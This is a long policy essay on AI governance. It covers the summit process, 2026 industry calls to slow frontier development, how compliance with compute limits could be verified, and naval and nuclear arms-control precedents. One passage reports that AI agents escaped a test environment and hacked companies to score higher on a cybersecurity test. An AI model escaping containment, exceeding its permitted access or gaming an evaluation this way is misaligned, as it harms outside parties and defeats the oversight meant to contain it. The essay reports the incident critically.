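Many ministers may have signed a sentence they had not thought much about. They could accept that a catastrophe was possible and still consider it too remote to justify losing investment. In 2025, Anthropic campaigned for laws that made developers more transparent. In a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Amodei, wrote that he now wanted binding rules like those for aircraft, with technical tests for frontier models, because the risks were "clearly here". This fits the idea that visible effects persuade people more than forecasts do, but that idea is hard to test for governments because nobody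 has a good record of what ministers privately believed.

### The countries left out

Chesterman notes that when the UN examined the seven most important AI initiatives in 2024, only the G7 members had joined all of them. Governments outside the G7 had reason to suspect that safety rules written by the countries with the technology would help those countries keep it to themselves.

The newcomers' distrust probably did not stop the process. Most of the governments that joined in Paris accepted a text that still mentioned safety, and the two countries that refused had helped found the summit series. More than a hundred governments later voted for the UN's scientific panel.

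Distrust probably had a less direct effect. A government that feels shut out may sign every declaration and still put its effort elsewhere. In the consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue, governments put help with skills and computing ahead of safety, and China offered that help through its own organisation. But this is weak evidence of distrust, because poor countries would want computers and trained staff even if they trusted the G7 completely.

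### The case that nothing collapsed

Some analysts would dispute that the momentum faded, because governments cooperate more on AI than they did in 2023. Three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration as the Bletchley one. The UN's Global Dialogue drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Even Velasco and colleagues, who still want the summits reformed, wrote in their 2026 update that the Paris and New Delhi summits had shown growing international engagement.

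The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, whose book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* Chesterman reviewed, offers the theoretical version of this view. Maas starts from the idea of a "regime complex", a set of institutions that have overlapping responsibilities and affect one another's work. Such a system has no single centre, so governments can try different approaches and learn from the results. This matches Natorski's finding that existing organisations added AI to their agendas, governments created new forums alongside them, and states kept the final say in both.

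Some of the evidence supports Maas. Velasco and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on the company commitments from Seoul, so a promise that the summits neglected survived in European regulation. Tanner and colleagues summarised a discussion whose participants thought the various forums were coming to agree on which risks matter, partly because of the two big scientific reports. The OECD also kept collecting company reports under the G7's Hiroshima process, even though G7 leaders did not mention the process in their texts at the Évian summit in June 2026.

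Chesterman finds this picture too optimistic. Maas often writes about what "we" should do, but the states and companies that could govern AI have different kinds of power and may have little reason to use them for a common purpose. Showing that the world needs good governance doesn't explain why these states and companies would provide it.

The overlap between forums also protects discussion better than oversight. If one forum stops discussing AI ethics, several more will continue. But discussion forums can't inspect a frontier model or order its developer to stop, no matter how many there are.

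Defenders of the no-collapse view might answer that three years is a short time and that shared terms and habits have to come before obligations. They may be right. So far, there is good evidence that activity and participation have not collapsed, but little evidence that these efforts have placed limits on developers. The no-collapse view would look much weaker if participation kept growing for several more years and still produced no obligations.

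### What 2026 adds

Two of the supposed obstacles seemed to shrink in 2026, when people who build frontier AI asked for restraint and the US and Chinese governments began talking about AI again.

Anthropic moved first, calling in June for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training and that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

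A week later, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next, including those of senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In the central passage, reproduced in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wanted these tools so that a slowdown would be possible later, but did not ask for an immediate one.

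Chief executives went further on 12 September. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

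On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for an American law, in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*:

- Developers must assess the risks of their models.
- Models undergo testing and audits.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
- Speed limits prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.
- The law controls how fast the most advanced models progress.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) add in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei suggested a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model could help develop the next one, and suggested giving government the power to block a model's training or release. The same day, Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

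These appeals weaken the claim that AI companies were the main obstacle. If they had been, their change of position should have led to action. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Much of the public resistance came from the president and his advisers. Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb fixed compliance costs that small ones can't.

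Sacks has a point about costs, and a few chief executives don't speak for the whole industry. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. A company can also publicly support restraint while privately fighting the details. So industry influence remains a plausible cause, while governments' own wish for growth looks stronger than before.

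The talks between Washington and Beijing show that rivalry doesn't rule out every agreement, but the rivalry influenced even the proposals to slow down. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's public policy chief, called in the same statement for safety tests and a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. In November Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

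The revival also means the change of government in Washington explains less than it seemed to in 2025. The administration that refused to sign in Paris set up a dialogue and an incident channel with China nineteen months later. It evidently objects to international institutions and rules more than to discussing risks, which supports Nawar's account of American policy. The revival also counts against weak organisation as the main cause, since two presidents and their trade officials restarted the talks without a permanent AI secretariat.

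The timing only partly supports the idea that greater alarm about the risks caused the revival. Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue in May, before OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape and before the public alarm of September. Earlier worries may have contributed. Chesterman notes that by mid-2026, concern about cybersecurity showed signs of changing governments' calculations after Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model. The later alarm may then have helped turn a vague plan into the September agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may require a full crisis, and nothing in 2026 has tested that.

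The employees' letter also pointed to a more practical obstacle. Even companies and governments that want to slow down together lack the tools to do it, and few would hold back without a way to know that their rivals were doing the same.

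## Does the difficulty of checking compliance block an agreement?

With the tools available in 2026, inspectors could check compliance with a rough limit on the largest data centres, but not with a precise limit on how developers train or use their models. This difficulty is a serious obstacle to a binding limit, but it can't explain why the summit declarations grew weaker, because they never contained a limit to check.

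### Why rivals refuse inspections

Two rivals that agreed to build fewer weapons could keep the same balance of power for less money, yet such agreements are rare. The usual explanation is that each side expects the other to cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this explanation is incomplete, because a government could remove the suspicion by letting inspectors in.

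They argue that inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. Inspectors who search a military base for banned missiles, for example, also learn how to attack the base. Inspection must therefore be thorough enough to make cheating too risky, without revealing so much that the other side would gain more from attacking or racing ahead than from keeping the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

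Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for banned weapons by 1996 but went on obstructing UN inspectors. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The inspectors needed to see the palaces where Saddam lived and to question the security office that guarded him, because it had also hidden the weapons programmes. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A more common explanation for the resistance is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject it, partly because captured recordings show his officials worrying that inspections would endanger the regime.

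Rivals can avoid the problem if they can monitor each other from outside, as satellites later allowed for the SALT limits on missiles. They can also design inspections that reveal less. For a 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles, the United States devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type, but not how the permitted ones worked. A neutral inspector who reports only whether a party has complied could also help, if both sides trust the inspector and neither can plant spies in the team.

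### An invented example

Suppose two rivals agree to limit a weapon. The numbers here are invented. A side that cheats gains 8 if the other misses it and loses 12 if the other catches it. If *p* is the chance of detection, the average gain from cheating is:

8 × (1 − *p*) − 12 × *p* = 8 − 20*p*

This reaches zero at *p* = 0.4, so the chance of detection must be at least 40%.

Suppose also that the deal saves each side 10, but that inspection exposes secrets, a loss to each side of 30 × *p*. At 40% detection, that loss is 12, so each side ends up 2 worse off than without a deal. Weaker inspection, with 30% detection, reduces the loss to 9, but cheating then brings an average gain of 2, so neither side can rely on the other.

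If better-designed inspections halve the cost of exposure, each side gains 4 at the same 40%. The table adds two further cases.

| Case | Detection needed | Cost of exposure | Result for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 40% | 12 | −2 |
| Exposure cost halved | 40% | 6 | +4 |
| Exposure cost halved, but undetected cheating gains 28 | 70% | 10.5 | −0.5 |
| Satellites alone provide the detection needed | 40% | 0 | +10 |

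The third case is the most worrying for AI, because both Washington and Beijing think a decisive lead could be very valuable. At the other extreme, nobody would need to check compliance if cheating gained nothing, and the ban on blinding lasers was close to that.

The example treats exposure simply as a harm, but in Coe and Vaynman's own model it matters because it may tempt the inspecting side to break the deal. They also find that if inspectors could learn only whether a party was complying, rivals could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This result assumes that rivals can bargain freely, so that a country expecting to win an arms race receives concessions worth as much as the victory. It is hard to imagine what China could offer the United States for its lead in AI.

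### Two properties of the technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why this trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. The difference depends on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and on how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and if the technology is used throughout both, a close look exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. The paper classifies 24 weapon technologies by these two factors and compares the results with the history of arms control.

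| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and combat aircraft: deals with limited inspections or none |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970: almost no deals |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". Satellites moved into it as they improved. In the 1960s they had few uses, and American analysts could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armies and businesses increasingly relied on satellites. American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989.

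They also expect military AI to fall into the dead zone. The differences between a military system and a civilian one are likely to be deep in the code, and a government that showed that code might expose many other systems that rely on similar software.

Coe and Vaynman's forecast about AI is less secure than their findings about weapons. Their 24 cases leave out technologies that merely improve other weapons, and AI is largely a technology of that kind. The forecast also concerns limits on military uses. If a limit covered every training run above a certain size, inspectors wouldn't have to tell civilian from military runs. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar possibility for the 1920s and 1930s, when governments couldn't agree on limits for land forces. A ban on making any motor vehicles would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones, but it would have meant giving up cars and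 lorries. A general limit on training runs would likewise be easier to check only because it restricted civilian AI as well.

### What outsiders could count

Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement focus on computing power, or compute, because it depends on physical equipment. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose capping the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model. They accept that this number is only a proxy for danger, but unlike danger it can be measured, and a cap takes effect before the model exists.

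*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared computing is used as its owner says, and that nobody is running large amounts of undeclared computing.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how well outsiders could find the undeclared part. They work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which supports an AI safety treaty, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, they report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest could probably be traced, but perhaps a million chips would still have unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15%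 of the chips, though it wasn't meant to be complete.

Satellites can find the big sites by their cooling equipment. The sizes below are measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Chips (H100 equivalents) | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
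| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with nothing distinctive |

In one test, a computer program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is hiding it, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

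A hidden site with 10,000 chips would be a slow way to train the very largest models. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the site would need about a month to reach 10^25 calculations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and about ten months to reach 10^26. But developers need less computing for the same result as their methods improve, so smaller sites, which are harder to find, become dangerous over time.

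New chips are easier to track than chips already sold because so few companies make them. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips use. Inspectors at a few factories could track each new chip to its destination, but this would not locate the chips already sold.

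Other parts of AI can hardly be counted. A better algorithm is an idea, so it needs no building and gives off no heat. Model weights are files that somebody can copy without removing the original. The same model can help a company find flaws in its own software or help a criminal exploit them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can confirm. No comparable test shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

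Better algorithms also make any fixed limit on computing out of date. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts revise the limit regularly. This is sensible, but rivals who had managed to agree on one limit would soon have to accept a lower one.

### Which tools are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. Inspectors could visit data centres today. Governments could also study trade data, ask cloud companies for their billing records and read electricity meters, although electricity use alone doesn't show whether a data centre is training AI or running a climate simulation. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's activity with 95% accuracy if the operator cooperates, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

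The tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. One is a meter inside each chip that counts its calculations and resists tampering. Another is "proof of training", in which a developer saves copies of a model at intervals and an inspector repeats parts of the run to confirm that it happened as described. Some chips can already prove what software they are running without revealing the details. But developers train frontier models on thousands of chips, and in April 2026 Ansari reported that this kind of proof did not yet work across many chips at once.

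Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the meters, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and the new chips would take another four years to become common enough. Even if the companies started now, the meters would not be widespread until between 2032 and 2034. Ansari warns that chip production may have spread to more countries by then, which would make it harder to control.

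Some other methods need no new hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of checks, including whistleblower protection, staff interviews and ordinary espionage. These can help expose a large secret project because it needs many skilled people, any of whom might talk.

The checks also don't have to be perfect. In the invented example, a 40% chance of detection was enough. Ansari argues that inspectors should aim to make tampering visible rather than impossible, as nuclear inspectors do. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, adds that people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and that rivals have reached arms control agreements even in tense times. But a party can tolerate a small violation only if it has time to respond. With AI, it may not have that time if a short lead can grow quickly.

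### What inspectors would learn

The harm from exposure depends on what inspectors examine. A list of data centres would show a rival how much computing power a country has and which sites to sabotage in a crisis. China would also worry that the list might reveal how its companies obtained advanced chips despite American export controls, which the United States could then tighten. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington kept these controls out of its September proposal to Beijing. Washington could probably not keep them out of talks about counting chips.

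Checking a training run exposes more, because an inspector who repeats part of it needs the model, the data and the method, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Ansari describes a proposal to run the check on a separate group of computers that both sides trust. Like the missile sensor of 1987, the check should ideally reveal little beyond whether the developer had complied.

Private ownership could make inspections easier to accept. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder where civilian companies own the sites and have no military role. Companies build most frontier models, but Fujimoto and Benz note that several have partnered with defence contractors. The more closely these companies work with the armed forces, the more a foreign inspector could learn from a visit.

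Even cooperation on safety can expose secrets. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes Jeffrey Ding's research on how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with rivals. The more complex the technology was, the more trust the two sides needed, because each risked giving away sensitive information. Ding and other Chinese and Western researchers also contributed to *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate. No plan for inspections yet has contributors from both sides.

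### Why the summit texts weakened anyway

None of the four AI summits produced a text that capped the size of a training run, the number of chips a country could own or the abilities of a model. A pledge to "continue to cooperate" does not require inspectors. France and India could have kept the Bletchley warnings in their summit texts without any new way to detect violations. Anyone could also see that the risk thresholds promised in Seoul never appeared.

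The difficulty of checking compliance also doesn't explain why the texts grew weaker between 2023 and 2026. Checking didn't become harder in that period, and researchers studied it in much more detail. The political causes, especially the pursuit of growth and the change of government in Washington, explain the decline better.

A defender of the verification argument could reply that governments never proposed limits because they knew they couldn't check compliance. That may help explain why even the Bletchley Declaration set none, but it wouldn't explain why later hosts dropped language that required no checks. The reported disputes in Paris were also about other subjects.

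A lack of verification can make a declaration easier to sign, as it probably did with the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons. Governments have also signed binding treaties without inspections, including those on blinding lasers and biological weapons. So whether an agreement needs checks depends less on whether it is binding than on how much a party would lose if its rival secretly broke it. Both the United States and China think they could lose an enormous amount if the other secretly broke a limit on frontier AI.

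For now, politics seems to be the first obstacle even to a binding limit. Inspectors and satellites could already check a rough cap on the largest data centres, but the US and Chinese governments are not known to have discussed one. But their priorities could change faster than the technology. If a serious accident persuaded both governments to seek a strict limit on training next year, the chip meters would still be years away. The AI company employees who asked for such tools in July 2026 therefore had good reason to ask before governments wanted a slowdown.

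Vaynman and Volpe suggest that in the meantime governments could agree to limit behaviour instead of capabilities, because the effects of an action are easier to observe than the contents of a computer. A ban on cyberattacks against hospitals, for instance, wouldn't require anyone to inspect a model. They acknowledge that governments could respond only after the damage was done. A late response may be acceptable for a cyberattack, but it would be of little use against an AI system that nobody could bring back under control.

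## Which agreements changed a technology contest between great powers?

Rivals have sometimes limited a weapon both were racing to build, even without inspections. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped a battleship race for about fifteen years, and the ABM Treaty of 1972 kept defences against long-range missiles very small for thirty years. In both periods, competition continued in weapons the negotiators had left out, such as heavy cruisers and missiles with several warheads.

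The agreements that changed a technology contest between great powers were cases of mutual restraint, in which rivals limit themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was a case of joint restraint of third parties, because the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep nuclear weapons from other countries while building more of their own. CoCom, a committee of Western governments that restricted technology sales to communist countries, practised denial, in which one bloc holds the other back without its consent. Mutual restraint requires the rival's signature, joint restraint also requires the signatures of third countries, and denial requires only the cooperation of allies.

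| Arrangement | Kind | Who accepted the limits | In force | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Mutual restraint | US, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | 1923–1936 | Number of cruisers and submarines |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Mutual restraint | US, Soviet Union | 1972–1977 | Warheads and bombers |
| ABM Treaty | Mutual restraint | US, Soviet Union | 1972–2002 | Offensive missiles |
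| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Joint restraint of third parties | Mainly states without nuclear weapons | Since 1970 | The five recognised nuclear arsenals |
| CoCom | Denial | Western exporters | 1949–1994 | Theft, smuggling and Soviet production |
| Controls on chip-making equipment | Denial | Exporters in the US, the Netherlands and Japan | Since 2019 | Older machines and Chinese production |

### The Washington Naval Treaty

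After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning more capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were then the main measure of naval power. Congress had voted in 1916 for a navy as strong as Britain's. Japan was trying to keep up on a much smaller income, and by 1921 its navy took about a third of the national budget. Britain had war debts, and Congress was growing reluctant to pay for the ships it had ordered.

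Japan had the most to fear from an unlimited race because it was the poorest of the three. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that limits on his own fleet could be worth accepting if the Americans had to shrink theirs. Many of his officers wanted a fleet with at least 70% of the American tonnage. But American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60%.

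The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets these ceilings:

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

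The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. With a few exceptions, nobody could start building one until November 1931. The three biggest navies also had to get rid of ships they had or were building. They had six months to make the first group unfit for war and eighteen to sink the ships, break them up or turn them into targets. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a set of slides by naval wargame designers, puts the total for scrapping at more than 1.6 million tons. The three navies kept about 1.4 million.

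A clause on bases made the lower ratio easier for Japan to accept. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to strengthen their bases on most of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Formosa (now Taiwan). An American fleet attacking Japan would have to fight far from its repair yards, so Japan had a reasonable chance of defending its own waters with 60% of the American tonnage.

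The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not provide for inspections. Governments promised to tell each other when they laid the keel of a replacement ship and how large it would be. They could not easily build an extra battleship in secret, because construction took years in yards that foreign attachés could watch. Japan and Italy instead cheated on smaller ships, building several cruisers that weighed more than the permitted 10,000 tons. The British discovered one of these violations when the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936.

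Much of the competition also moved to cruisers. The treaty limited the weight and gun size of each cruiser but not the number a country could have, and navies soon treated the upper limits as the standard design. To fit 8-inch guns and high speed into 10,000 tons, designers gave up armour. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, describes two early French examples as "virtually unprotected". A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on limits, but in London in 1930 negotiators capped heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. They also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

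The treaty also encouraged the building of aircraft carriers. Each country could convert two large hulls that it would otherwise have scrapped. The Americans built the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* this way, and the Japanese built the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, both of which took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The negotiators had classed existing carriers as "experimental" and could hardly have known that carriers would replace battleships as the most important warships.

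Many Japanese officers came to see the ratio as a humiliation. In November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, whose government had accepted the London limits, and he died the next year. The Washington treaty would continue past the end of 1936 unless a signatory gave two years' notice, which Japan did in December 1934. In 1937 Japan laid down the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the old weight limit and had 18-inch guns. Builders hid the hull behind rope screens, and American intelligence underestimated the ship for years.

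Without the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval race would probably have slowed but not stopped. Money was short everywhere, and in the 1920s the United States built fewer cruisers than the rules allowed. But it had fifteen capital ships under construction in 1921 and would probably have finished most of them, and Japan would have tried to respond. Under the treaty, Britain started two permitted battleships in December 1922, and none of the three main naval powers started another until 1937. The treaty didn't prevent the Pacific war, and its restrictions on bases left the Philippines and Guam weaker when it came.

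### What the 1972 agreements froze

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were competing to build long-range nuclear missiles and anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot them down. Each race intensified the other, because the obvious way to overcome a defence is to fire more missiles at it. The Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1* notes that the United States had not increased its missile force since 1967, while the Soviet Union was adding about 200 land-based missiles a year.

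Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One of them, the ABM Treaty, allowed each country to defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a missile field, with at most 100 interceptors at the missile field (treaty text, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). In 1974 the two governments cut this to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota.

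The Interim Agreement froze offensive launchers for five years. The table lists its terms, as given in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), and the last two rows show the Pentagon's public estimates of warheads on long-range missiles and bombers.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, upper limit | 710 | 950 |
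| Missile submarines, upper limit | 44 | 62 |
| Bombers and warheads | No limit | No limit |
| Warheads, mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| Warheads, January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

The Soviet Union got higher limits because the United States was ahead in warheads, accuracy and bombers. Either side could put more missiles on submarines within its limit, but only by dismantling older launchers.

Neither country let the other's inspectors in. Each used its own satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's or hide weapons from them. The agreement counted launchers because satellites could detect a silo but not the number of warheads on the missile inside. A joint commission dealt with doubtful cases. In 1973, for example, the Americans noticed new silos in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets said they were underground command posts. The American government eventually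 accepted this explanation, though the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* still listed the silos among alleged Soviet violations.

### How the arms race moved into warheads

The most important gap in the Interim Agreement was its lack of limits on missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and this omission was deliberate. The United States began testing these missiles in 1968. In 1969, Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms control agency, proposed that both countries "stop where we are", which would have frozen launchers and prohibited multiple warheads. He warned that leaving weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

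Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, reconstructs from American records how Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger defeated this idea. Nixon forbade Smith to propose the wider freeze to the Soviets. In 1970, under pressure from Congress, the White House proposed a ban on testing and deploying multiple warheads, but not on producing them, and demanded on-site inspections that it expected Moscow to reject. The Soviets offered to ban production and deployment, but not testing, and refused inspections. Each proposal favored the side that made it, because the Americans had already tested multiple warheads and the Soviets still needed to.

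Nixon had little interest in arms control and said of SALT, "I couldn't care less about it." But the Vietnam War had left him without public support for a larger arms race. An agreement on launchers let him limit the race where the Soviets were moving faster and continue it where he thought America would stay ahead.

The American lead did not last, because the Soviet Union deployed its own multiple warheads from 1974, on larger missiles that could carry more of them. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn’t* (2008) puts these warheads at the centre of the Soviet build-up. *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) counts about 2,550 long-range Soviet warheads in 1972 and 11,540 in 1989. Its count is higher than the Pentagon's.

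The new missiles were also more dangerous in a crisis. When each missile carries one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for every missile it destroys. A missile with several accurate warheads can destroy several others in their silos, so both sides have more reason to fire first. *SALT II*, an official history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, describes how this became the main worry of American defence officials in the next round of talks.

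The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977. Its successor, SALT II, set some limits on missiles with multiple warheads. The Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan and the Senate never ratified the treaty, but both countries formally observed its main terms until 1986, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026. In response, the Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* proposed that the five recognised nuclear states freeze their launchers, the unit negotiators had used in 1972.

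The ABM Treaty lasted much longer. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and tore the radar down. The treaty ended because the United States wanted defences against smaller nuclear powers. George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, and construction began on a missile defence site in Alaska a few days later, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

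It is hard to say how much the launcher freeze achieved. At 200 missiles a year, the Soviet Union could have added another thousand in five years, while the Americans had no plans to build more launchers. But the *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), which put the administration's case for the agreement, conceded that perhaps the Soviets "did not intend to go above present numbers". The unsigned ban on multiple warheads would probably have made a much bigger difference, but Kieninger says nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted it.

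The case for the ABM Treaty is stronger, though the treaty probably prevented less than it seems to have. Congress was already sceptical of missile defence, and in 1975 the House voted to shut the North Dakota site the day after it became fully operational, because a large attack would have overwhelmed it. The United States might not have built a big defence even without a treaty. But without one, Soviet planners could not have relied on American restraint, and they would have had a good reason to build still more warheads.

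### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union had more shared interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries than in limiting their own. By 1964 Britain, France and China had nuclear weapons too. The Soviets particularly wanted to keep them from West Germany, while the Americans feared that every new nuclear power would raise the risk of a local war drawing in the superpowers. After the Americans dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several member countries, which the Soviets saw as a step towards a German bomb, the two governments worked out most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together.

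Hatz summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to stop the spread of nuclear weapons only when each was vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping it. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union rejected the American Baruch Plan for international control because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American advantage.

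The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries that had not tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promised never to acquire one and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they could use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The five countries that had tested one kept their arsenals and promised to negotiate "in good faith" on disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline or numerical limits. By Norris and Cochran's count, the Soviet Union had about 1,700 long-range warheads in 1968 and more than six times as many twenty years later.

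Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency originally concentrated on the nuclear material that governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a member, had been running a large secret nuclear programme, partly at sites next to the ones they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency introduced a stronger agreement that gave inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to sign it.

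John F. Kennedy feared that nuclear weapons would spread quickly, and people usually compare the results with his forecast. Montilla, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives the forecast as 10 nuclear states by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Other accounts quote 25, which Kennedy mentioned as a possibility for the 1970s.

| Year | Kennedy's forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
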